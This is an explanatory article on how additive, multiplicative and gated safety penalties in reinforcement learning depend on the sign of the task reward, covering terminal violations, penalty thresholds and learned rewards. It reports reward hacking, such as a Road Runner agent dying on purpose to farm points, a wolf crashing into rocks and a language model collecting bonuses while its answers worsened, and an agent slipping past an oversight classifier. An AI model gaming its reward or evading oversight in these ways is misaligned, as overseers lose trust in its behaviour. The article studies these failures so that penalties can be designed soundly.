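# How Additive, Multiplicative and Gated Safety Penalties Depend on the Sign of the Task Reward

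## What a safety penalty has to do

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and adjusts itself so that the scores rise. The score covers only what the designer put into it, so a robot that earns points for speed will overload its motors if that makes it faster. Designers who want to rule out certain acts often use a safety penalty, which changes the score whenever one of those acts occurs.

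Designers try to make a forbidden act less attractive by subtracting from the program's score, scaling it down or withholding it. Whether this works depends on the score the program would have earned without the penalty, and above all on whether that score is positive or negative.

### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step the environment is in some state, which for a robot is the position and speed of every joint. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and training changes the policy. The task reward is the number the agent receives for doing the job, before any safety term. A violation is an act or state that the designer's safety rule forbids.

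An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, which may be success, failure or a time limit. The agent trains to maximise its return, the discounted sum of rewards over the episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a task with a single reward of 1.0 at the end and $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that finishes in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has a return of 0.84, so the shorter route is the better policy.

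Which policy is best depends only on how returns compare. If every episode has the same length, adding 10 to every reward raises every return by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. (This isn't true if the agent can make episodes longer or shorter, which matters when a violation ends the episode.) A designer can therefore put zero wherever is convenient, and conventions vary a good deal between tasks.

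### Where the sign of the task reward comes from

Rewards are mostly positive in tasks about making progress. In CartPole, the agent receives +1 for every step on which it keeps a pole upright. In the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a standard test with a simulated two-dimensional runner, the reward is forward speed minus an effort term equal to 0.1 times the squared size of the action. The action consists of six torques between −1 and 1, so full effort subtracts 0.6 per step. At that effort, the cheetah has to exceed 0.6 metres a second before its reward turns positive. An untrained cheetah that thrashes on the spot gets negative rewards, which can turn positive within the same training run as it learns to run.

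Designers tend to give negative rewards for time or effort when they want an agent to hurry or save energy. In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, a car trying to climb out of a valley receives a reward of −1 for every time step until it reaches the flag or hits the 200-step limit, so even the best return is negative. In one version of the foundation's simulated robot arm task, the reward is minus the distance between the hand and its target, so it is never positive.

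Many tasks give both positive and negative rewards. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* subtracts 0.1 times the squared action at each step and adds 100 when the car reaches the goal, so an episode is a long run of small negative rewards with at most one large positive one. Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, rewards movement towards a goal, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that the total reward can become negative if the agent moves far away from the goal.

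The task reward can also be zero. A sparse reward is non-zero only on success, so an agent that has not yet succeeded receives only zeros. Sparse rewards are natural for tasks that are either done or not done, such as proving a theorem or delivering a parcel.

### Four ways to change the reward

Let $r$ be the task reward on a given step. If a violation occurs on that step, the agent receives $r'$ instead. Otherwise it receives $r$.

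An additive penalty subtracts a positive amount $c$:

$$r' = r - c$$

The size of the penalty can vary. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* subtracts a coefficient times the torque that a robot applies to its motors, so the penalty grows with the torque.

A multiplicative penalty scales the task reward by a factor $m$, normally between 0 and 1:

$$r' = m\,r$$

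Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, train a four-legged robot with an arm this way. Their factor is $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ grows with the size of the violation. They cap $\delta$ at 0.25 for soft limits such as joint speed and set it to 1 for hard ones such as a fall. (In their method $\delta$ also reduces the reward on later steps, which is a separate effect.)

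A gate withholds the task reward after a violation and pays a fixed amount, the floor, instead. With a floor of zero,

$$r' = 0$$

which is the multiplicative penalty with $m = 0$. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a paper on stopping language models from writing needlessly long answers, accordingly describes multiplication as a continuous version of gating. It also gives a good reason to prefer multiplication to addition. When the authors added a bonus for brevity, the model could collect it whatever the quality of the answer, and training collapsed into short, bad answers at every weight they tried. Multiplied in, brevity is worth nothing without task success. The argument presupposes, however, that the task reward does not fall below zero.

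With a negative floor $f$, the gate pays

$$r' = f, \quad f < 0$$

*AUDITPLAN* (2026) uses a gate of this kind in safety training for language models. The model first commits to a plan for handling a request and then answers. When the plan is correct, a safe answer earns a base reward of +2.0 and an unsafe answer earns −2.0.

### The deterrence condition

A safety penalty works, as far as the reward is concerned, if the best safe behaviour earns more than the best violating behaviour once the penalty is in place:

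$$\max_{\text{safe } \pi} G'(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\text{violating } \pi} G'(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy and $G'$ is its expected return under the changed rewards. The inequality is strict because at a tie the agent has no reason to prefer either policy. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), a study of agents in a small simulated world, also counts a tie as a failure.

The smallest case has one step and two actions. Suppose the safe action earns $s$ and the violating action earns 1 more. The table shows the violating action's value under each penalty when $s$ is 10, 0 and −10.

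| Safe action | Violation, no penalty | Subtract 3 | Halve | Gate paying 0 | Gate paying −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 8: deters | 5.5: deters | 0: deters | −20: deters |
| 0 | 1 | −2: deters | 0.5: violation wins | 0: tie | −20: deters |
| −10 | −9 | −12: deters | −4.5: violation wins | 0: violation wins | −20: deters |

In the bottom row, halving and the zero gate make the violation more attractive. The violation leads by 1 with no penalty, by 5.5 with halving, and by 10 with the zero gate. Adding either penalty to a task with negative rewards would create an incentive to break the rule.

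In general, let the violating action earn $s + g$, where $g$ is the gain from violating. Then

- subtracting $c$ deters if $c > g$;
- multiplying by $m$ (below 1) deters if $s > \dfrac{m\,g}{1-m}$;
- a zero gate deters if $s > 0$;
- a gate with floor $f$ deters if $s > f$.

The safe reward $s$ cancels out of the condition for subtraction but not the other three. With $m = 0.5$ and $g = 1$, halving deters the unsafe action only if the safe action earns more than 1, so halving fails in the middle row as well as the bottom one.

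### Differences, and where zero lies

Subtracting a penalty lowers a reward relative to others by the same amount wherever the designer has put zero. Multiplying a reward by a factor between 0 and 1 moves it towards zero, which lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one. For example, halving a reward of −10 raises it to −5. A zero gate sets the reward to zero.

Shifting every task reward by the same amount can change which penalties deter the violation. If every reward is raised by 20, the safe action earns 30, 20 or 10, and all four penalties deter the violation in every row. If every reward is instead lowered by 20, the safe action earns −10, −20 or −30, and halving and the zero gate both favour the violation in every row. The floor of −20 then deters it in the first row, ties in the second and fails in the third. The floor worked in the original table only because −20 was below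 everything the safe action could earn. The penalty that subtracts 3 deters the violation in every version of the table.

Subtraction has its own weakness because its effect depends on the units of the task reward. If every task reward is multiplied by 10, the gain from violating becomes 10 and a penalty of 3 no longer deters in any row, while halving and the zero gate deter in the same rows as before. In Balogh's simulated world, an agent earns 3 for bringing water to a thirsty person and some other amount for continuing its own task. If the agent receives a penalty of 3 for neglecting the person, it still prefers neglect whenever its own task earns more than 6.

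Some real tasks fall in the bottom row. The robot arm mentioned above also has a so-called sparse reward of 0 at the target and −1 everywhere else. Adding 1 turns this into the textbook sparse reward, 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, and the best policy stays the same if episodes have a fixed length. But if a gate sets the reward to 0 whenever the arm hits something, a collision gets the same reward as an ordinary unsuccessful step in the textbook version, and the same reward as holding the hand on the target in the original.

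Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues found the same problem in legged robotics. Designers of walking robots usually subtract small penalties for power use and jerky motion, so the reward on a given step can be negative. If the task reward is 1 and the penalties total 3, the step's reward is −2. A violation with $\delta = 0.25$ raises it to −1.5, and one with $\delta = 1$ raises it to 0. The problem is worse because motions that use a lot of power often also break the limits on torque and speed. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues replace each penalty with a positive reward, $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, where $\psi$ is the quantity to keep low and $\mu$ is a constant. This reward is 1 at $\psi = 0$ and falls towards zero as $\psi$ grows.

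When every term is at or above zero, the factor can no longer raise a reward, but it may still fail to deter violations. If the factor halves the reward, a violation that lifts the reward from 0.5 to 1.5 before the penalty still yields 0.75, more than the 0.5 from the safe action. The paper accepts this for its soft limits and expects some violations to remain whenever they raise the reward enough.

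Negative floors need the same check in each case. In *AUDITPLAN*, a safe answer after a wrong plan gets a base reward of −0.5, to stop the model from being safe by accident. An unsafe answer after a wrong plan gets 0 under the rule for all remaining cases, so its base reward is higher. The full reward adds other terms, including one for safety, and their weights determine whether the safe answer scores higher overall.

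Pula, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Penalty-based Bidirectional Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, argue that withholding reward is too weak for safety and that designers should penalize violations directly. In their example, a car earns 10 for reaching its destination and 5 for stopping at a red light. They argue that if running the light only forfeits the 5, the car may run it to take a shortcut, whereas a penalty of 20 would discourage it. On those figures alone, though, withholding the 5 is enough, because the car earns 15 if it stops and arrives but 10 if it runs the light and arrives.

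The worry becomes real once the score falls with time. Suppose each second subtracts 1 and the light stays red for 30 seconds. Stopping now scores −15 and running the light scores 10. A penalty of 20 lowers the score for running the light to −10, which is still higher than −15 because the violation gains 25.

### A wrong optimum and a failure to learn

Wherever the table shows that the violation earns more reward, the optimal policy breaks the rule, so longer training or a better algorithm only makes the agent break it more reliably. A different problem arises when the optimal policy is the right one but training never finds it. Murphy points out that even a correct reward function can be hard to optimise, especially if it is sparse. An agent improves by comparing outcomes, and if all its early attempts score zero, it can't tell which were better.

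Gates can cause this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes a model that learned to collect bonuses for desirable behaviours while its answers got worse. The fix was a gate that gave the bonuses only for correct answers. Correctness was measured by F1, which scores overlap with a reference answer and gives partial credit, so the gate opened on a fair share of attempts. On a task so hard that F1 is near zero almost every time, the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing from the bonuses.

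A zero gate on a sparse task reward has the same problem. Suppose a robot arm earns 1 for placing a glass on a shelf and 0 otherwise, and the gate sets the reward to 0 if anything breaks. The deterrence condition holds, since a clean placement earns 1 and a placement with breakage earns 0. But until the first clean placement, a careful attempt that falls short and a clumsy one that smashes three glasses both earn 0, so the reward doesn't favour care. A subtracted penalty gives the clumsy attempt a lower reward from the first breakage onwards. However, an arm that has never succeeded can avoid every penalty by keeping still, and then it never discovers the reward for placing the glass.

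Idleness can be the optimal policy rather than a failure to learn. When ICLR Blogposts trained the Half Cheetah with a penalty coefficient of 10 or 100 on torque, it applied no torque and stayed still. With a coefficient of 1, it had run with an average torque of 0.39 and received a reward of about 1,500 over 1,000 steps, or roughly 1.5 per step. With a coefficient of 10, the same gait would incur a torque penalty of 3.9 per step, while standing still would incur none. Training had probably found the optimum, and the coefficient was too high. The deterrence condition still held, because doing nothing is safe and scores higher than violating the constraint.

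A designer can often tell these cases apart before training by comparing the total modified reward for a safe way of doing the job, a way that breaks the safety rule, and doing nothing. If breaking the rule or doing nothing earns the most, the formula or its numbers have to change. If the safe way earns the most and the trained agent still does not take it, the reward may be fine and the agent needs help finding the behaviour. For language models, *What Broke & Why* suggests supervised training first, partial credit, or a curriculum that starts with easier tasks.

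## When a violation ends the episode

Subtracting 3 deterred the violation in every version of the one-step table, wherever the designer had put zero. That result depends on the agent's later rewards being the same whether or not it breaks the rule. A terminal violation, such as a car crashing, a walking robot falling over or a drone flying into a wall, ends the episode, so the agent loses all the rewards it would have received afterwards. If those rewards are positive, losing them is a second penalty in addition to the designer's. If they are negative, the violation lets the agent avoid them, and the subtracted penalty has to outweigh that benefit.

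### The same crash at −1, 0 and +1 a step

Suppose a car can drive safely forever and earns the same reward $r$ on every step. Its return is

$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $100r$, so the return from safe driving is −100, 0 or +100 when $r$ is −1, 0 or +1. If the car instead crashes on its first step, it receives $-c$ and the episode ends, so its return is $-c$ in all three cases.

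With a task reward of −1 a step, the penalty has to exceed 100 to make crashing worse than driving. With a penalty of 60, the car loses 60 by crashing and 100 by driving, so the best policy is to crash immediately. Driving for 50 steps first would bring the total loss to about 76. At 0 a step, any penalty above 0 is enough. At +1 a step, no penalty is needed, and driving would still be better than crashing if the car received a reward of 99 for crashing.

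The general condition shows what has changed. Let $g$ again be the gain from violating, counted on that step alone, and let $V$ be the return from the next step onwards if the agent behaves safely. If the episode carries on as before after a violation, $\gamma V$ appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, which leaves the earlier condition $c > g$. If the violation ends the episode, only the safe side keeps it:

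$$c > g - \gamma V$$

The sign of the task reward comes back in through $V$.

*ReBound* (2026), a paper on training cars to drive fast, sets out how this enters a standard algorithm. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q$ of the return that follows each action, and repeatedly moves it towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,\max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ ranges over the actions available there, and $d$ is 1 if the action caused a collision and 0 otherwise. After a collision, the target is just the final reward. With a reward of −1 per step, the target for continuing to drive converges to $-1 + 0.99 \times (-100) = -100$. The target for a collision with no penalty is −1, so the algorithm correctly learns that colliding gives a much higher return.

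Most tasks end sooner than never. Suppose a safe car reaches its destination in 20 steps and the episode ends there. At −1 a step its return is

$$-\frac{1 - 0.99^{20}}{1 - 0.99} \approx -18.2$$

| Reward per step | Safe driving forever | Penalty needed | Safe arrival in 20 steps | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −100 | above 100 | −18.2 | above 18.2 |
| 0 | 0 | above 0 | 0 | above 0 |
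| +1 | +100 | none | +18.2 | none |

The shorter task needs a smaller penalty because crashing avoids fewer steps. The threshold falls as the car gets closer to its destination, reaching about 9.6 with 10 steps left. In the bottom row, the car has no incentive to crash or to arrive, because either one stops the rewards. If it can circle the block indefinitely, it earns 100.

The 18.2 also assumes that the car has already learned the route. A car that wanders until a 200-step time limit loses about 87. With a crash penalty of 50, the deterrence condition holds for a competent car, which does better by finishing (−18.2) than by crashing (−50). But a car that has only ever wandered gets a better score from crashing than from anything else it has tried, and it may settle into crashing before it first reaches the destination. A bonus of 100 for arriving on the twentieth step raises the competent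 car's return to about 64, so that it needs no crash penalty, but doesn't help a car that has never arrived.

### Adding a constant to every reward

The rows of the table differ only by a constant, so adding 1 to every reward turns each row into the next. (Strictly, the constant also goes on the crash step, which moves the thresholds by 1.) In an episode of $T$ steps, adding $b$ to each reward raises the return by

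$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

If $T$ is the same for every policy, the increase is too, so the best policy does not change, as in the earlier fixed-length example. If the agent controls $T$, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

In the 20-step task, the reward is −1 per step and the penalty for a crash is 10. The car can crash at once, finish the task or drive around forever.

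| Constant added | Crash at once | Finish in 20 steps | Drive around forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −18.2 | −100 |
| 0.5 | −9.5 | −9.1 | −50 |
| 2 | −8 | +18.2 | +100 |

In the first row the best policy is to crash, in the second it is to finish, and in the third it is to drive around forever. Finishing is best only for constants between about 0.48 and 1. A designer who sees the agent crash and responds with a large bonus for staying alive can overshoot that range, so that the agent drives around forever instead.

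The constant matters because the agent stops receiving it when the episode ends. An ended episode is equivalent to one that continues forever in an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and where every reward is 0. If the designer adds the constant there too, every return rises by $100b$ and the order of the three policies never changes. Crashing still ranks first in this example, so removing the effect of episode length does not fix a penalty that is too small.

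It does help to keep giving the agent the negative task reward after the crash. Suppose the endless task gives a reward of −1 per step, and the car keeps receiving it after crashing. Crashing then has a return of $-(c + 99)$, compared with $-100$ for driving on, so the penalty $c$ only has to exceed 1 to make crashing worse. When the crash ended the episode, the penalty had to exceed 100.

### Death as a reward of zero

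In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a version of this result for very general agents. They study AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment, though no computer could run it. At each step, the agent acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI's models of the world assign probabilities to the next percept, and for technical reasons these can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that no percept arrives, which they treat as the agent's death.

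They show that dying in this sense has exactly the same value as entering a state that pays 0 forever. Nobody has to choose that 0 or write it down, since it follows from how the agent adds up expected rewards. Two theorems then describe an agent that knows its true environment:

- If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death.
- If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever it has one.

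Both proofs use the fact that certain death has value 0. In the first case, Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value. That value must be positive, so the action is better than dying. In the second case, every way of staying alive has a negative value, so dying is the best option.

Reinforcement learning researchers normally treat a positive linear change of reward, which multiplies every reward by a positive number and adds a constant, as harmless. Moving the rewards from the range 0 to 1 into the range −1 to 0 is such a change, but it turns a self-preserving agent into a self-destructive one. The added constant is responsible because it shifts every reward except the 0 that follows death, whereas the multiplication leaves every sign unchanged. Martin and colleagues note that a designer can avoid this by giving the model an explicit death state and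 setting its reward along with the others.

The theorems cover only rewards of one sign. When an agent can expect both gains and losses, whether ending the episode deters it depends on the total, as it did for the car with a bonus for arriving. The theorems also assume that the agent already knows how dangerous its environment is. AIXI has to learn this, and it observes only histories in which it has survived. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the chance of dying, along the path it takes, goes to zero even where the true risk is not zero. The loss of positive rewards would then do very little to deter it from risking death, because it would no longer expect to lose them. An agent in ordinary training can learn the risk more easily, since it goes through thousands of episodes and learns from the ones that ended early.

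Martin and colleagues also suggest that the effect could serve as a tripwire against runaway self-improvement, because an agent with negative rewards might shut itself down once it became capable enough to find a way. They call the proposal tentative and accept that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. For example, an agent that crashes a car to save time has no reason to choose a way of stopping that is harmless to others.

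### Learned rewards can have the same bias

When designers train a reward function from examples, its sign can come from a formula chosen without regard to episode length. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a single step came from the expert, and the agent receives a higher reward for steps with a higher $D$. One common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and another is $\log D$, which is never positive. Both rank individual steps in the same order, but continuing the episode raises the agent's total reward under the first and lowers it under the second.

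Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step back never occurs in the expert's demonstrations, so its reward is roughly 0. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of each policy's steps, so the discriminator outputs $D = 1/2$ and the reward is about 0.30 (using logarithms to base 10). For the last step into the goal, $D = 2/3$ and the reward is about 0.48. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route returns about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for the step from 1 to 2 were less than about 2% of the reward for the last step.

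The sign of the reward alone can produce behaviour that looks like successful learning. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every step, which made the reward a positive constant with no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The Hopper task is mostly to stay upright, and any positive constant reward encourages that.

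The same positive reward failed completely when a robot arm had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. A third formula, which can be positive or negative, failed in a different way. Early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes a clumsy agent from the expert, so nearly all the rewards are negative, and the agent commonly learned to end the episode early instead of learning to imitate the expert. As with the wandering car, what matters during training is the sign of what the agent currently earns, which can be negative even when the expert's behaviour would earn a positive return.

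Their remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state as well. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, the discriminator can learn to associate the absorbing state with the expert and reward the agent for being there. With this change, the arm learned both of its tasks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes as a drawback that the method turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires extra terminal states in every environment.

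Learning rewards from human preferences leaves the constant undetermined. In the usual method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and training fits a reward function that gives the preferred clip a higher total. Both clips have the same length, so adding a constant to every reward raises both totals equally, and comparisons cannot determine the constant. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proved that when episodes can differ in length, even unlimited comparisons under this method may not identify a reward function with the correct optimal policies. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) adds that the arbitrary constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable, and suggests that this may partly explain why researchers so often force every task to a fixed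 length.

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, set the sign of the reward by hand. Their rewards come from decision trees fitted to preferences between simulated flights, and they constrain the rewards in each tree to be all positive or all negative. For a landing task they chose negative rewards, because the episode usually ends in success and they didn't want the aircraft to linger. For two tasks with a fixed length of 20 steps they chose positive rewards. They call that choice arbitrary, and it is, because the agent can't change the length of the episode. In the landing task, negative rewards would also favour flying into the ground if that ended the episode.

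One of the fixed-length tasks shows why it matters that the episode continues after a violation. An aircraft has to chase another without dropping below an altitude of 50. The scoring rule that stands in for human judgement subtracts the distance error on every step, and a further 100 on every step spent too low. An aircraft stuck 60 units from its target, when the ideal distance is 20, loses at least 40 a step and 800 over the episode. Diving increases that loss. If the designers had ended the episode at the first breach, an aircraft that dived at once would have lost only a little over 140.

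Designers can also prevent the problem by keeping rewards at or above zero. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) does this in its model of a human who stops an agent that behaves badly. Every reward lies between 0 and 1 and a stopped agent earns 0, so the agent never gains by being stopped.

### Road Runner and the wolf

Two well-known cases of agents that learned to die look alike but work differently. The first comes from the Atari game Road Runner, in which the player collects birdseed and runs from a coyote. The game gives points for progress, so by the reasoning above, an agent would avoid a death that ended the game. But *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that got itself killed on Level 1. Dying at a precise moment sent it back to repeat part of that level, where it earned more than on Level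 2, which takes a long time to master. The agent kept earning points after it died, and $V$ was higher after the violation than without it.

Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum that would never trap a human player. They tried to prevent it by having a person block fatal moves for the first few hours and then training a classifier to take over. An early version worked for about 16 million frames, until the agent learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner, a position the classifier apparently didn't recognise as dangerous. After they corrected mistakes in the training labels, the death rate fell to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. They also tried subtracting a penalty larger than the agent's best possible score, which satisfies the deterrence condition, but the deaths did not stop during training.

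The second case is a game in which a wolf hunts sheep. The wolf gains 10 points for catching a sheep and loses 1 for running into a rock and 0.1 for every second, according to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, the ChinAI newsletter's account of a Chinese article that quotes one of the designers. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf was running into rocks. The designer, who goes by Sdust, explained that it lost fewer points that way than by chasing sheep and failing to catch them.

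Leaving aside discounting and the time it takes to reach a rock, a failed chase scores lower than a crash once it lasts over 10 seconds. But crashing is the best policy only for a wolf that hardly ever catches a sheep. If a chase lasts 20 seconds and succeeds with probability $p$, its expected reward is about $10p - 2$, which is better than the −1 for crashing when $p$ exceeds 0.1. Sdust blamed the crashing on too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep with more. A larger penalty would have made crashing a bad choice earlier in training. At −3 for hitting a rock, even a wolf that never caught anything would have done better to keep chasing for up to 30 seconds.

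## How large a subtracted penalty must be

When a violation ends the episode, a subtracted penalty deters it if $c > g - \gamma V$, where $g$ is the immediate gain from violating and $V$ is the return the agent would still have earned by behaving safely. Designers rarely know either number. In real tasks, unlike in the examples so far, the penalty also arrives some steps after the decision that caused it, and the agent can collect rewards in between. For example, a car ten metres from a wall at 100 km/h hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing.

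### States where failure is already certain

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) work out how large the penalty must be when failure comes after a delay. They define the viability kernel as the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A car that still has room to brake is inside the kernel, but a car going too fast to stop in time is outside it even before it crashes. An agent that leaves the kernel fails after a finite number of steps whatever it does.

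Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty $c$ from the reward when the agent fails, and failure ends the episode. Massiani and colleagues assume that the environment is deterministic and that an agent that can no longer avoid failure can delay it for at most $T$ steps. Under these assumptions, they prove that a finite threshold $c^*$ exists. If $c$ exceeds $c^*$, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the kernel and earns as much task reward as any safe policy can.

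Raising the penalty further does not change which policies are optimal in the kernel. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so a larger penalty lowers only the returns of policies that fail.

For an agent that acts in discrete steps, the threshold is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

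- $R_{\text{doomed}}$ is the highest task reward on any step outside the kernel. The fraction after it adds up $T+1$ discounted steps, so the product is the most that a doomed agent can collect before the episode ends.
- $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it. Their difference is the largest possible immediate gain from violating.
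- $V_{\min}$ is the return of the best safe policy from the worst state in the kernel. If it is negative, subtracting it raises the threshold.
- $1/\gamma^T$ makes up for discounting, since a penalty that arrives $T$ steps late counts for only $\gamma^T$ of its size.

If the agent fails as soon as it leaves the kernel, $T$ is 0. If the failed state also gives no reward, the formula reduces to $\gamma c > g - \gamma V$, which is the earlier condition with the penalty applied one step later. The formula uses the worst case for every term, so a smaller penalty is often enough.

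The threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot receives a reward of -1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can rest with a reward of 0. If it drives off the near edge, it receives +1 per unit of time while it falls, and then breaks. Time is continuous, and a reward loses about 63% of its weight with each unit of delay. Crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time. The penalty for breaking has to exceed 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit, 39 if it takes 3, and 295 if it takes 5.

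Up to a point, an agent that cares more about the future needs a smaller penalty, because it discounts the delayed penalty less. With a fall of 1 unit, the threshold is 59 when the robot discounts rewards five times as fast as in the first example, and about 4.2 when it discounts them somewhat more slowly than in that example. The threshold rises again to 5.4 when the robot discounts them ten times as slowly, because it then gives full weight to the unpleasant drive across the shelf.

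Designers can avoid exponential growth in the required penalty by penalising the first step that makes failure certain. If the episode ended at the edge of the shelf, a penalty of about 1 there would be enough, compared with 295 at the end of a 5-unit fall.

### Where the reward lies

Massiani and colleagues also computed thresholds for a simplified satellite. Its state is its height and vertical speed, and it controls a thruster that pushes it up or down. It fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. The discount factor is 0.6 per step, so rewards more than a few steps away count for very little. They varied only the task reward.

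| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | any above 0 |
| 1 when at rest at the target height, 0 elsewhere | any above 0 |
| 1 when near the target height at any speed, 0 elsewhere | 111 |
| −1 when moving fast, minus the squared thrust | 136 |

In the first two rows, the satellite can't earn any reward once failure is unavoidable, and it never loses reward by staying safe, so any penalty makes failure the worse option. In the second row, it can also reach its target from every state in the kernel, so it would avoid failure even without a penalty.

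In the third row, the reward is never negative, but a satellite can earn some of it outside the kernel. One that passes the target height too fast to stop still earns 1 on each step it spends nearby. In the fourth row, all the rewards are zero or negative, and the satellite receives some of the negative ones inside the kernel. It may have to fly fast or fire its thruster to avoid failure, and the negative rewards for doing either stop once it has failed.

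Both numbers are much larger than the rewards. A satellite that earned 1 on every step forever would have a discounted return of only 2.5. The discount factor of 0.6 explains most of the difference, because it reduces a penalty of 111 that is eight steps away to less than 2.

Positive rewards inside the kernel and negative rewards outside it never raise the threshold. Designers seldom know where the kernel ends, so they can't always follow this rule. Rewarding only task completion is one way to follow it, provided failure is still avoidable whenever the agent completes the task.

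The theorem describes exact values, but neural networks only estimate them. In an exact calculation, a larger penalty lowers the value of doomed states and does not change the value of safe ones. When one network estimates both, a large penalty on doomed states can also lower the estimates for safe states across the boundary. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

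### Charging for every step after the violation

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a bound that needs much less information. After a violation, their agent stays in the unsafe state forever and loses $C$ on every step. They assume that an agent that can no longer avoid a violation reaches one within $H$ steps, and that every task reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$.

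The proof compares the best case for a doomed agent with the worst case for a safe one. At best, the doomed agent earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then loses $C$ on each step after that. At worst, the safe agent earns $r_{\min}$ forever. With both returns multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to clear the fractions, the safe agent does better if

$$r_{\min} > (1-\gamma^{H})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H} C$$

which rearranges to

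$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

Thomas and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$ in their experiments. With these values, $C$ must exceed 0.11 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and 1.11 if they lie between −1 and 0. Lowering every task reward by 1 therefore raises the required $C$ by exactly 1, which keeps the unsafe state equally far below the others. At this discount factor, a penalty of $C$ on every step forever adds up to $100C$, so the equivalent one-off penalties are about 11 and 111.

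The bound agrees with the example of the car that earned −1, 0 or +1 a step. When every reward is the same, $C$ only has to exceed $-r_{\max}$. At −1 a step, the penalty for being crashed has to be more than 1 a step. At +1, a crashed car can even receive a positive reward, as long as it is smaller than the reward for driving.

The bound from Thomas and colleagues needs less information, but it does not account for where the rewards lie. For a satellite that receives a reward of 1 only when at rest at its target, Massiani and colleagues found that any positive penalty works. The bound still requires a penalty above $1/\gamma^H - 1$, because it allows for a satellite that can no longer avoid failure but receives a reward of 1 on every step.

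The algorithm learns a model of the environment and uses it to simulate what would follow from states the agent has already visited, so the agent can learn from simulated violations as well as real ones. The algorithm updates $C$ during training from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.

Thomas and colleagues tested it on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant", a humanoid and the half cheetah. In all four tasks, a violation ended the episode. The standard rewards for the hopper, ant and humanoid include a constant bonus for every step the robot stays upright. They removed this bonus because it would have discouraged falling regardless of the penalty. Their algorithm matched or exceeded the reward of four rival safe-learning methods, with a fraction of the violations. When they fixed $C$ by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower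 learning.

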